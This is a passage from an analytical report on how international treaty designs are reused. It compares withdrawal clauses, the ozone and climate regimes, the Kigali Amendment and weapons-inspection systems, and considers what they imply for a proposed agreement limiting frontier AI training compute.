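These studies also measure wording, not whether the agreements with the most copied text worked better or worse than the rest. They show that treaty text is easily copied, which supports only the first half of the claim's fourth premise. The second half, that a reused design keeps working on a new problem, needs different evidence.

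Peacock and colleagues also ask, but do not answer, whether boilerplate might be less common on new issues, where negotiators are less sure what the problem is, and more common where less is at stake. If so, treaties on AI or engineered pathogens would probably contain less copied text than trade agreements do.

### A clause that did cross subjects

Withdrawal clauses are a good place to look for wording copied between treaties on different subjects, because every treaty has to deal with the possibility that a party will want to leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that lacks such a clause unless all the parties consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Negotiators therefore usually include a withdrawal clause.

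*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the exit terms of arms control, ozone and climate treaties. The table lists them by date.

| Treaty | Grounds for leaving | Notice | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | None needed after about 14 years | 2 years, after which the treaty ends for everyone | Japan gave notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Extraordinary events | 3 months | North Korea, disputed |
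| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Extraordinary events | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Extraordinary events | 3 months | None |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | None needed after 4 years | 1 year | None |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | None needed after 4 years | 1 year | None |
| START I, 1991 | Extraordinary events | 6 months | None |
| New START, 2010 | Extraordinary events | 3 months | None, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
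| Paris Agreement, 2015 | None needed after 3 years | 1 year | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Extraordinary events | 12 months | None |

Six of the ten treaties use the same withdrawal formula. A state may leave if "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty", have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. Each state judges for itself whether this has happened. The earliest example in Finke's survey is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Negotiators used the formula again four years later in treaties on missile defences and biological weapons, and later in the two START treaties.

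The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is the most surprising case, because no state that has such weapons has joined it. Its drafters kept the withdrawal formula, but lengthened the notice period and added a rule that a state at war stays bound until the war ends. The nuclear powers were not there to insist on the old wording, so the drafters more likely kept it because it was familiar. The formula was still in use after almost half a century, far longer than the trade studies would suggest. Labour clauses lose much of their resemblance within a few years.

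The withdrawal wording spread from nuclear to biological weapons treaties but stayed within arms control. Environmental treaties use a different formula. A state that wants to withdraw must wait three or four years after the treaty takes effect and then give a year's notice, but it doesn't have to give a reason. The climate treaties took this formula, along with much of the rest of their structure, from the ozone treaties.

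The split probably arose because the two groups of negotiators had different fears. A government that limits its weapons worries that a rival will suddenly pull ahead, and wants to be able to leave quickly if that happens. Environmental damage builds up slowly, so an emergency exit matters less, and a compulsory wait gives a new treaty time to take hold. Habit may explain as much of the split, because arms control and environmental diplomacy have largely separate specialists who look to their own past treaties.

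The later history of these clauses is a modest test of whether copied text has the same effect on a new problem. The Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties have the same exit terms, except for how long a state must initially wait before it can give notice. No state has ever left the ozone treaties, but the United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and gave notice again in 2025. The clause cannot account for this difference, which must come from what a state gains or loses by leaving.

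The arms control formula has an equally mixed record. The United States used it to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, arguing that the treaty prevented it from building defences against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea used it to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other parties still don't accept that it has left. No state has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but that is a poor sign of success, because a state that can cheat unnoticed has little reason to leave openly. As Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin admitted that his country had broken the convention.

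### How an AI agreement would end

None of the treaties in Finke's survey contains a test for when its restrictions have achieved their purpose and can end. Their exit clauses mainly cover states that want to leave early. Most supporters of AI limits, however, want the limits to last only until advanced AI is safe to build, so an AI agreement would need such a test.

Finke assumes a cap on training compute, like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which the parties would raise in steps as certain conditions were met. Choosing those conditions is difficult, and Finke rates the candidates on four criteria: how accurately they track the real risk, how easily everyone can tell that they have been met, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether earlier treaties have used anything similar. A fixed expiry date rates well on precedent and clarity but indicates very little about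 whether AI has become safe. Measures of progress in safety research and in society's preparations would track the risk best but have almost no precedent.

Other candidates also have problems. The parties could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but a quiet period under restrictions is weak evidence about what would happen without them, and someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could deliberately cause an incident. The parties could instead let a council of experts decide, but governments may not accept its view of how much risk is tolerable.

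Finke's proposal therefore postpones the decision. The restrictions would apply from the start and run for five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The parties would then have to agree to the conditions. If they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any state could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

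Most of this is at least partly borrowed. The withdrawal clause comes from arms control, and the idea of settling the hard details later comes from the 1985 ozone convention, a framework convention under which research came first and limits later. Finke reverses that order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned. States would accept the limits immediately and decide later how to lift them.

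A withdrawal clause copied from another treaty may need a new notice period. Finke imagines a country outside an AI agreement that acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. Members would need to be free to respond before it was finished, and the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. That figure would be irrelevant to a treaty on pathogens, even if its drafters copied the rest of the clause word for word. It could also become too long for AI if construction gets faster. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw altogether if no outside country had a realistic chance of building the most advanced AI.

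The proposal is weakest in the fifth year, because the parties must agree both to the new conditions and to any extension. A government that wanted to resume development could reject every set of conditions and then refuse more time. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of parties decide instead, which would prevent some vetoes but make the agreement harder for states outside the group to accept.

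If states found conditions that worked, the method might be useful in other fields. It suits dangers that research could eventually make manageable, such as a line of biological experiments that governments suspend until they have adequate safeguards. It is much less useful for nuclear warheads, which research will not make safe to use.

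## The ozone treaty as a model for the climate treaties

The climate treaties are the best-known case of a successful treaty serving as the model for a harder problem. Climate negotiators took much more than exit terms from the ozone treaties. When they began work around 1990, governments had just agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, describes that agreement as a model for both the 1992 climate convention and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, and finds the results disappointing.

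### How the ozone treaties work

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift upwards and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Thinner ozone lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but European governments thought the science was too weak to justify the cost.

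The Vienna Convention of 1985 was a framework convention whose parties promised only "appropriate measures" against damage to the ozone layer. That year, scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 percent since 1957, and the talks became more serious. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 and committed industrialised countries to halving their use of CFCs by 1998. *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes this target as a compromise between an American proposal for a 95 percent cut and a European proposal for a freeze.

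Halving CFC use would not have saved the ozone layer, but the parties had made the protocol easy to tighten. They can lower the limits on chemicals it already covers by a vote that binds all parties, including those that voted against. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate the main CFCs by 2000, and by 1998 they had adjusted or amended the protocol seven times.

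Before each change to the ozone treaty, its parties consult a panel of technical experts, many of them from the industries concerned, about which uses of ozone-depleting chemicals have workable substitutes. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) that this encouraged invention, because companies had a reason to develop a new substitute once they could see that it would lead to a new phase-out.

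Developing countries got easier terms. For ten years they could increase their use of CFCs up to a ceiling, and then they had to halve that use over the next ten. India and China had pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced more than 90 percent of the CFCs. In 1990 the parties added the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer countries' costs of complying. The fund had collected $2.27 billion by mid-2007.

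The protocol also bans trade with countries outside it, both in the controlled chemicals and in products that contain them, such as refrigerators. To support this, it limits each country's consumption (production plus imports minus exports) as well as its production. A member therefore can't meet its target by closing its factories and importing the same chemicals.

### What the climate negotiators took over

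The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 resembles the Vienna Convention. Nearly every state joined the climate convention and accepted its aim of preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate, but it contains no numerical limits, largely because the United States opposed them. Negotiators added limits in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Industrialised countries were to cut their combined emissions to an average of about 5 percent below the 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. The targets were cuts of 7 percent for the United States, 6 percent for Japan and 8 percent for the European Union.

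| Feature | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Protocol to a framework convention | Protocol to a framework convention |
| Limits | National targets for each group of chemicals | National targets for six kinds of greenhouse gas combined |
| Duration | Permanent | Five years, with later periods left to new talks |
| What counts | Production and consumption | Emissions within the country |
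| Developing countries | Delayed limits | No limits |
| Money for developing countries | A fund that covers the cost of complying | Mainly credits for individual projects that cut emissions |
| Trade with outsiders | Ban on the chemicals and products containing them | No restriction |

The climate negotiators kept the ozone treaty's approach of a framework followed by a protocol, its national targets with dates, and its principle that poorer countries should do less. They took that principle much further than the ozone negotiators had. Developing countries refused any limit until the industrialised countries, which had caused most of the problem, had shown that they would cut their own emissions.

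Kyoto's negotiators left out the ozone treaty's trade measures and put very little in their place. Under rules agreed in 2001, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to consent to its own limit for that period, so it could hold out for one loose enough to cancel the penalty. The protocol also required an amendment before any penalty could be legally binding, and the parties never adopted one.

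### How the two regimes turned out

All 198 parties to the Montreal Protocol have accepted limits on CFCs and have together phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the office that runs the treaty. The ozone layer recovers slowly because the old chemicals stay in the air for decades. The 2025 hole over Antarctica was among the five weakest since 1992, according to the UN's weather agency, WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, but The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that scientists at two US agencies attribute its size to unusual winds. They still expect recovery by the 2070s.

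Emissions from the countries with targets under the Kyoto Protocol fell by 5.9 percent between 1990 and 2003, slightly more than the protocol required. But most of the drop came from the economic collapse of central and eastern Europe, where emissions fell by 37 percent. Russia's target was its 1990 level, and by 1997 its emissions were already about 30 percent lower, which left it with a large surplus of permits to sell. Countries that had to make real cuts did much worse. By 2005, Canada's emissions were 25 percent above their 1990 level, while its target was 6 percent below.

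The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, and Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave. The remaining countries with targets all complied, although Sunstein and Barrett, writing before the deadline, had both expected many of them to fail. The 2008 recession helped, as did credits that several countries bought abroad. Kyoto's main failures were therefore limited participation and weak targets, and global emissions kept rising throughout.

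CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so the ozone treaty helped the climate too. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, cites an estimate that by 2007 the treaty had cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto was meant to.

### Sunstein's figures

Sunstein thinks the difference arose mainly because the United States expected to gain enormously from the Montreal Protocol and to lose from the Kyoto Protocol. The table gives his figures for the United States in billions of dollars (1985 dollars for Montreal and 1990 dollars for Kyoto).

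| Case | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all parties comply | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal, United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, all parties comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto, United States acts alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The Montreal figures are US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates from the time, which Sunstein takes from one of Barrett's books. The estimated benefits come mainly from preventing skin cancer. The EPA projected more than five million American deaths by 2165 without controls and about 200,000 if CFC use were halved. By these estimates, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent even if no other country had acted.

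Sunstein compiled the Kyoto figures from *Warming the World*, a book by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The benefits are small because, by their calculation, the protocol would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. It put no limits on China or India, and it barely lowered emissions elsewhere. The zero in the last row is Sunstein's own rough assumption.

The two halves of the table are less comparable than they look. The EPA counted lives saved nearly two centuries ahead and used a relatively low discount rate (the rate at which analysts mark down future gains), which favours any policy with distant benefits. A lower rate would also have raised the benefits of Kyoto. Kyoto's costs are uncertain too. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates for the United States run from $91 billion, if countries could trade permits worldwide, to $852 billion, if they could not trade at all. Even the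 lowest is several times the $12 billion benefit, so on their view of the damage from warming, Kyoto was a bad deal for the United States whatever the trading rules.

Sunstein estimates the world's net gain from Montreal at more than $900 billion and its net loss from Kyoto at between $119 billion and $242 billion. But Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, concluded that the total benefits of the Kyoto cuts should exceed their costs, provided countries made them in the cheapest way.

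Sunstein's better evidence may be that governments changed sides. Britain, home to Imperial Chemical Industries, a leading maker and exporter of CFCs, resisted controls on them for years. It was among the keenest supporters of action on climate, at a time when its emissions had already fallen for other reasons. The United States moved in the opposite direction. Differences in cost can explain both reversals, but a general difference in how much Europeans and Americans care about the environment can't.

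### Objections to the cost-benefit account

In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Orszag and Dinan, who both worked at the US Congressional Budget Office, accept that governments weigh costs and benefits but dispute the numbers. They point out that Nordhaus and Boyer converted a possible catastrophe costing a quarter of the world's income into a much smaller, certain loss and divided it among countries. Orszag and Dinan would treat emission cuts more like insurance. People buying insurance will pay more than the average loss to avoid ruin, and a disaster in one region would also harm the others. The American benefit could then be far above $12 billion.

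They also find a problem with Sunstein's remedy, a worldwide carbon tax or permit system that includes developing countries. On the damage estimates he uses, 2.5°C of warming would cost the United States 0.45 percent of its GDP and China 0.22 percent, compared with 2.83 percent for Europe and 4.93 percent for India. Other countries would probably have to pay China to join, and much of the money would come from the United States, which would make the deal worse for Americans. This objection seems right, and it makes Sunstein's account more pessimistic than he intended. If he is correct about what drove American policy, better drafting would not have saved the Kyoto Protocol. Either the cost of cutting emissions or the American view of the danger had to change.

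Magraw, in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, doubts that such calculations had much influence. He worked in the US government from 1992 to 2001 and recalls no commonly accepted analysis behind its climate policy. He blames the policy on a Congress hostile to regulation, an administration close to the oil industry and suspicious of international law, and a Senate that had stopped approving environmental treaties. His title comes from President George W. Bush's reported answer when one of Magraw's staff asked him at a White House ceremony in 2001 why he wouldn't sign Kyoto.

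Magraw also thinks it is meaningless to price Kyoto by itself, since its negotiators meant it as the first of several steps and developing countries were waiting to see whether rich countries would take that step. This is a fair criticism of the table, but it does less damage to Sunstein's broader point, because he says repeatedly that a rough sense of the costs mattered more than any formal study.

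The Senate's behaviour in 1997 supports Sunstein here. Magraw is right that senators never voted on the Kyoto Protocol, because no president sent it to them. But months before the Kyoto conference, they voted 95–0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones. The vote took place under a Democratic president, well before the administration that Magraw mostly blames. A decade earlier, the Senate had voted 80–2 for strong action on ozone.

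In *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, Grundmann (2012) calls the cost-benefit explanation of the ozone treaty a rewriting of history. He credits a coalition of scientists and officials at the EPA, NASA, the State Department and the UN Environment Programme with pushing the treaty through despite White House resistance. Luck also helped, since American manufacturers already faced CFC rules at home and wanted their European competitors to face them too, and European resistance weakened after the Greens first entered the German parliament.

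Grundmann relies heavily on the memoir of Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. Sunstein quotes the same book, in which Benedick calls a cost-benefit study by the president's economic advisers "a major break" in the fight within the administration. Grundmann and Sunstein can both be right. The study came too late to have started the campaign for international controls, which American officials had been requesting since 1983, but it did help the officials who wanted strong controls defeat those who didn't. That would have been much harder if the study had shown a loss of $313 billion.

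### Why everyone else joined

Sunstein's figures explain why the United States led on ozone, but they do little to explain why nearly two hundred other governments followed, many of which expected to gain much less. Skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens light-skinned people, and the damage is worst far from the equator. According to Legal Planet, the countries that made ozone-depleting chemicals were largely the ones that would suffer from them, and they needed a treaty mainly to keep other countries from taking over the business.

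The ozone treaty benefited from the small number of CFC manufacturers. They were diversified chemical companies for which CFCs were not especially profitable, and they were best placed to make the replacements, so a worldwide phase-out gave them a new market in place of the old one. DuPont, the largest producer, warned that production would move to countries outside the treaty unless participation was broad. Climate negotiators had no comparable group of companies. Oil and coal companies earn most of their money from fuel, and in the 1990s nothing could replace it at a similar price.

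Barrett puts more weight on the trade ban. It would have stopped a country outside the treaty from trading CFCs with members or selling them products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Staying out became more expensive with each country that joined. The threat was also credible, because members would have benefited from carrying it out. Without the ban, production would have moved to countries outside the treaty, hurting members' industries and undoing their cuts. Barrett notes that members never had to impose the ban.

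That last fact makes the argument hard to test, because the record looks the same whether a threat worked perfectly or was unnecessary. China and India joined in 1991 and 1992, after the parties had agreed on the fund, so money may have mattered more to them than trade. Substitutes were also getting cheaper in those years. Still, the ban and the fund both addressed how to make joining worthwhile for a country that would rather stay out, a problem Kyoto's negotiators left almost untouched.

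This doesn't mean the climate negotiators should have copied the ozone treaty's trade ban. The ozone negotiators originally planned to extend it to products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, but gave up when experts found this impractical. Almost any trade measure for carbon would also have to depend on how goods were made. Making two identical steel beams can cause very different emissions, depending on how the mills got their electricity, and a customs officer can't see the difference. A cruder ban on goods from non-members would be easy to apply, but Barrett thinks other states might not believe a threat so costly to the countries making it, and that carrying it out could start a trade war.

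Barrett therefore proposed separate agreements for particular gases and industries instead of a single climate treaty. Each agreement would use whatever means of enforcement suited it. This would lose some of the efficiency of Kyoto's single basket of gases, which let countries make the cheapest cuts first, but he thought enforceable agreements would achieve more.

The members-only rule for advanced chips in the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would work much like the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members. A later treaty could use such a rule only for identifiable goods that members control and outsiders want.

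### The Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) allow a more direct comparison, because both the ozone and climate treaties have tried to control them. Manufacturers adopted HFCs as replacements for CFCs. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, but some trap thousands of times more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Kyoto covered them from the start, as part of its basket of gases.

Kyoto had at least one perverse result. It let rich countries earn credits by paying for emission cuts in developing ones, and many of the first credits went to chemical plants for destroying HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making a common refrigerant. The legal scholar Michael Wara, whom Barrett cites, calculated that destroying the gas could have cost less than €100 million, about €4.6 billion less than the credits were worth. Plants could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the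 refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more of it.

In 2009 Barrett suggested two ways to phase out HFCs. Governments could amend the Montreal Protocol, which was already working, or they could copy its design in a new protocol to the climate convention. Barrett preferred the new protocol, but governments chose to amend the existing one, and after seven years of talks they adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016.

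Supporters of adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol first had to explain why an ozone treaty should cover gases that do not destroy ozone. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) gives the legal justification that the Vienna Convention's duty to protect people and the environment extends to changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer. The simpler, practical case was that HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, largely because HFCs were replacing chemicals phased out under the protocol, and substitutes existed for many uses. Limits on production and consumption also suited these gases better than limits on national emissions.

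The Kigali Amendment's schedule for cutting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) gives developing countries more time, as the original Montreal Protocol did for earlier chemicals. Industrialised countries began cutting in 2019 and must be 85 percent below their baselines by 2036. Most developing countries froze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80 percent by 2045, while a group that includes some of the hottest countries starts in 2028 and has until 2047 to reach 85 percent. The Multilateral Fund again pays for the work in developing countries. If everyone complies, the Ozone Secretariat expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

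Almost all parties have met their first targets under the Kigali Amendment, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties to the Montreal Protocol had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. They include the United States, whose Senate consented in 2022 but had never considered the Kyoto Protocol.

The extension has its own problems with monitoring and funding. Measurements of the atmosphere show more HFC-23 than countries report, so somebody is releasing it unknowingly or without reporting it. When the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, they responded only by encouraging governments to share data and asking scientists for more analysis. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. They also gave the fund $695 million for the next three years, down from $965 million in the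 previous package, and nearly half of the new total was left over from earlier funding. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had put the need at $1.23 billion or more.

### Extending a treaty and copying it

Montreal's design has clearly worked better than Kyoto's for HFCs. The comparison is not perfectly fair, since the Kigali Amendment came almost two decades after Kyoto, when substitutes were better and cheaper. But the gases and many of the companies were the same, so the difference can't be explained by the usual excuse that climate change is a harder problem.

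Extending the ozone treaty also had advantages over copying it, because the fund, the expert panel and national licensing systems already existed, and officials in nearly every country had spent years working with the refrigeration industry. Under a new protocol to the climate convention, governments would have had to build most of this again while still arguing about who should pay for cutting carbon dioxide. Even so, the extension took seven years to negotiate.

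Nobody tried Barrett's other option, so we can't conclude from Kigali that a faithful copy would have failed. Kyoto applied part of the ozone treaty's design to a very different problem, while Kigali applied the whole design to a very similar one. That similarity probably explains much of Kigali's success. It also limits how far anyone could extend the ozone regime, since its experts would be of little help in closing coal plants.

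An AI treaty would probably be easiest to extend in the same way, to dangers that involve the same companies and equipment. AI models built to design proteins or pathogens are an obvious candidate, because their developers may use the same chips and data centres that inspectors would already be watching. Warheads and power stations have no such connection to the AI industry, so negotiators dealing with them would have to copy the AI treaty rather than extend it, and would need to work out which parts had made states join and obey it.

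## Weapons inspection as a model, from nuclear to chemical to biological

Governments developed international inspection for nuclear material, adapted it for chemical weapons with some success, and then spent six and a half years trying to adapt it for biological weapons, without success. This failure is more informative than Kyoto's because the biological negotiators tried to copy the part of the earlier model that mattered, while Kyoto's negotiators left out the ozone treaty's trade measures.

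### Keeping accounts of nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear power and to check that states were not using it to build bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made these checks, called safeguards, compulsory for all its members except the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

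Safeguards resemble a financial audit. Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and reports every change. Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports and measure the material themselves. They install seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has moved material between visits. According to an IAEA overview, inspectors on routine visits can enter only certain "strategic points" in a plant, where they expect material to pass.

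Auditing works because bombs need materials that are scarce, hard to make and fairly easy to measure. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as about enough for one bomb. A gap of that size in the accounts needs an explanation. In a plant that handles tonnes of plutonium a year, a loss of 8 kilograms can fall within the measurement error, which is one reason the agency also uses cameras. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

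Inspections can miss activities that a government doesn't declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run an extensive secret weapons programme while the IAEA visited its declared sites every year and noticed almost nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* traces the Additional Protocol, which governments agreed on in 1997, to this discovery.

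The protocol is voluntary, but states that accept it must describe everything from their uranium mines to their waste sites, as well as related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can then enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already inspecting the site. They can also take samples elsewhere to look for traces of secret work.

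By June 2026 the agency had concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states was in peaceful use, and it was still evaluating another 63 that had accepted the protocol, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Inspectors had been unable to verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared earlier. They can measure uranium as easily in Iran as anywhere else, but only if the government gives them access to it.

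### What the chemical treaty changed

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons outright for all 193 of its members. Its inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose founders modelled it on the IAEA, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Both agencies reserve seats on their governing bodies for technologically advanced states. The IAEA's board has 35 members and reserves 13 places for states with advanced nuclear technology. The OPCW's council has 41 members and reserves places for the states with the most advanced chemical industry in each region.

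The negotiators could not copy nuclear accounting unchanged, because ordinary industry handles huge amounts of many chemicals that also have military uses. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is a raw material for plastics. They sorted chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and made inspections stricter for those closest to a weapon. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as nitrogen mustards, along with their immediate ingredients, which have almost no civilian use. Schedule 2 includes chemicals with some commercial use, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers phosgene and other chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Inspectors can also visit plants that make other organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

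The table combines the inspection rules in the OPCW's *Three Types of Inspections* with the size limits that Singapore Customs gives to companies there.

| What the plant handles | Plants open to routine inspection | Minimum notice | Length of visit | Visits to one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals | All declared plants | 24 hours | Set by the OPCW | About one or two a year |
| Schedule 2 chemicals | Those above a limit that depends on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours | At most two a year |
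| Schedule 3 chemicals | Those making over 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours | At most two a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Those making over 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours | At most two a year |

Inspectors rarely visit most chemical plants. UNIDIR's *Lessons learned from the CWC* (2020) shows that annual industry inspections rose from 208 in 2010 to 241 in 2014, then stayed at 241 until 2019. Members had declared more than 5,000 industrial sites in 2014, so an average site could expect an inspection about once every twenty years. Nuclear safeguards try to account for the material itself, whereas the chemical system checks a sample of declarations and relies on the chance of inspection to deter cheating.

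Routine visits also miss undeclared plants, so the negotiators added the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any place in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Inspectors can arrive 12 hours after the accused state receives notice. The two sides may then negotiate the boundary of the site until 72 hours after the arrival, and the accused state can cover equipment unrelated to the accusation. The inspection can last up to 84 hours.

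Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. The AI treaty draft by Scher and colleagues reverses this default by requiring consensus for an inspection to go ahead, which makes it much less bold than the original.

Nobody knows how well challenge inspections work under the chemical treaty, either. By October 2014, more than 17 years after the treaty took effect, no state had requested one. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, points out that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty without asking for an inspection. He mentions political calculations, the need to protect intelligence sources, and the fear that the accused would demand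 an inspection in return. As with the ozone treaty's trade ban, the power to request inspections may have deterred violations or may have had no effect.

Syria committed the clearest known violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention by continuing to use chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. OPCW members suspended its rights in 2021, but Russian vetoes protected it in the UN Security Council. The chemical negotiators had copied a weakness of the nuclear system along with its strengths, since neither the OPCW nor the IAEA can punish violators on its own authority.

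### The attempt to inspect biology

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built up Biopreparat, a secret programme that employed more than 50,000 people. Western governments learned its true size from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

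In 1991 the members appointed a group of experts, known as VEREX, to look for workable ways to check compliance. Formal talks on a binding protocol began in 1995 in a separate body, the Ad Hoc Group (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). This later group produced the draft protocol, which Wasil and colleagues mistakenly attribute to VEREX. By spring 2001 the draft was 343 pages long, with the many disputed passages in brackets. The group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, then wrote a 218-page compromise version.

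The negotiators usually took the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model. Under Tóth's text, members would declare certain facilities, including some that worked on defences against biological weapons or handled listed germs and toxins. A new organisation, which delegates nicknamed the OPBW, would make regular "transparency visits" to some of the declared sites.

On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, called this a double rejection because the United States also ruled out further work on such an agreement. The State Department published the full speech in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001).

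Mahley mainly argued that the chemical model did not fit biological weapons. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so the plants that make them need recognisable equipment, and economics limits the number of plants. Members could declare them all, and any other plant would look suspicious simply for being undeclared. In biology, almost any facility of reasonable size could be used for weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and the number kept changing.

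The protocol would therefore have covered a nearly arbitrary selection of facilities, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of those. Most visits would also have been in countries with large biotechnology industries, which Mahley considered the least likely to cheat. American officials had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information.

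Yet Mahley also objected that ordinary visits could reveal too much. A plant's capacity shows how large a market its owner expects, and the layout of a production line may make it efficient. A company that used its right to hide such things might look guilty, and a competitor could exploit the suspicion. The two objections are compatible, because an inspector can see how a company arranges its fermenters without finding out what it grew in them last month.

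Some of Mahley's objections concerned American interests more than biology:

- The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme of any country in the talks. Mahley argued that strict declarations would expose its secrets, while looser ones would let a cheat hide work in facilities that nobody had to declare.
- Some delegations wanted parallel export controls to end once the protocol took effect. Mahley refused to give up the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate controls on exports that could help make chemical or biological weapons.
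- The text failed to meet conditions that he considered necessary for ratification by the United States. He admitted that some of these conditions could in theory allow abuse.

### The supporters' case

Few other governments agreed with him. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that in the two days before the speech, statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had backed Tóth's text as the basis for a final agreement.

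Their side had support in Washington too. At a congressional hearing two weeks earlier, the former American arms negotiator James Leonard conceded that the protocol was clearly imperfect but said that "our interests would be served and our security enhanced" by completing it (International Information Programs, 2001). Someone could accept every fact in Mahley's speech and still agree with Leonard, because Leonard was comparing the protocol with the existing treaty, which had no inspections, while Mahley wanted to know whether the protocol would give governments justified confidence that others were complying.

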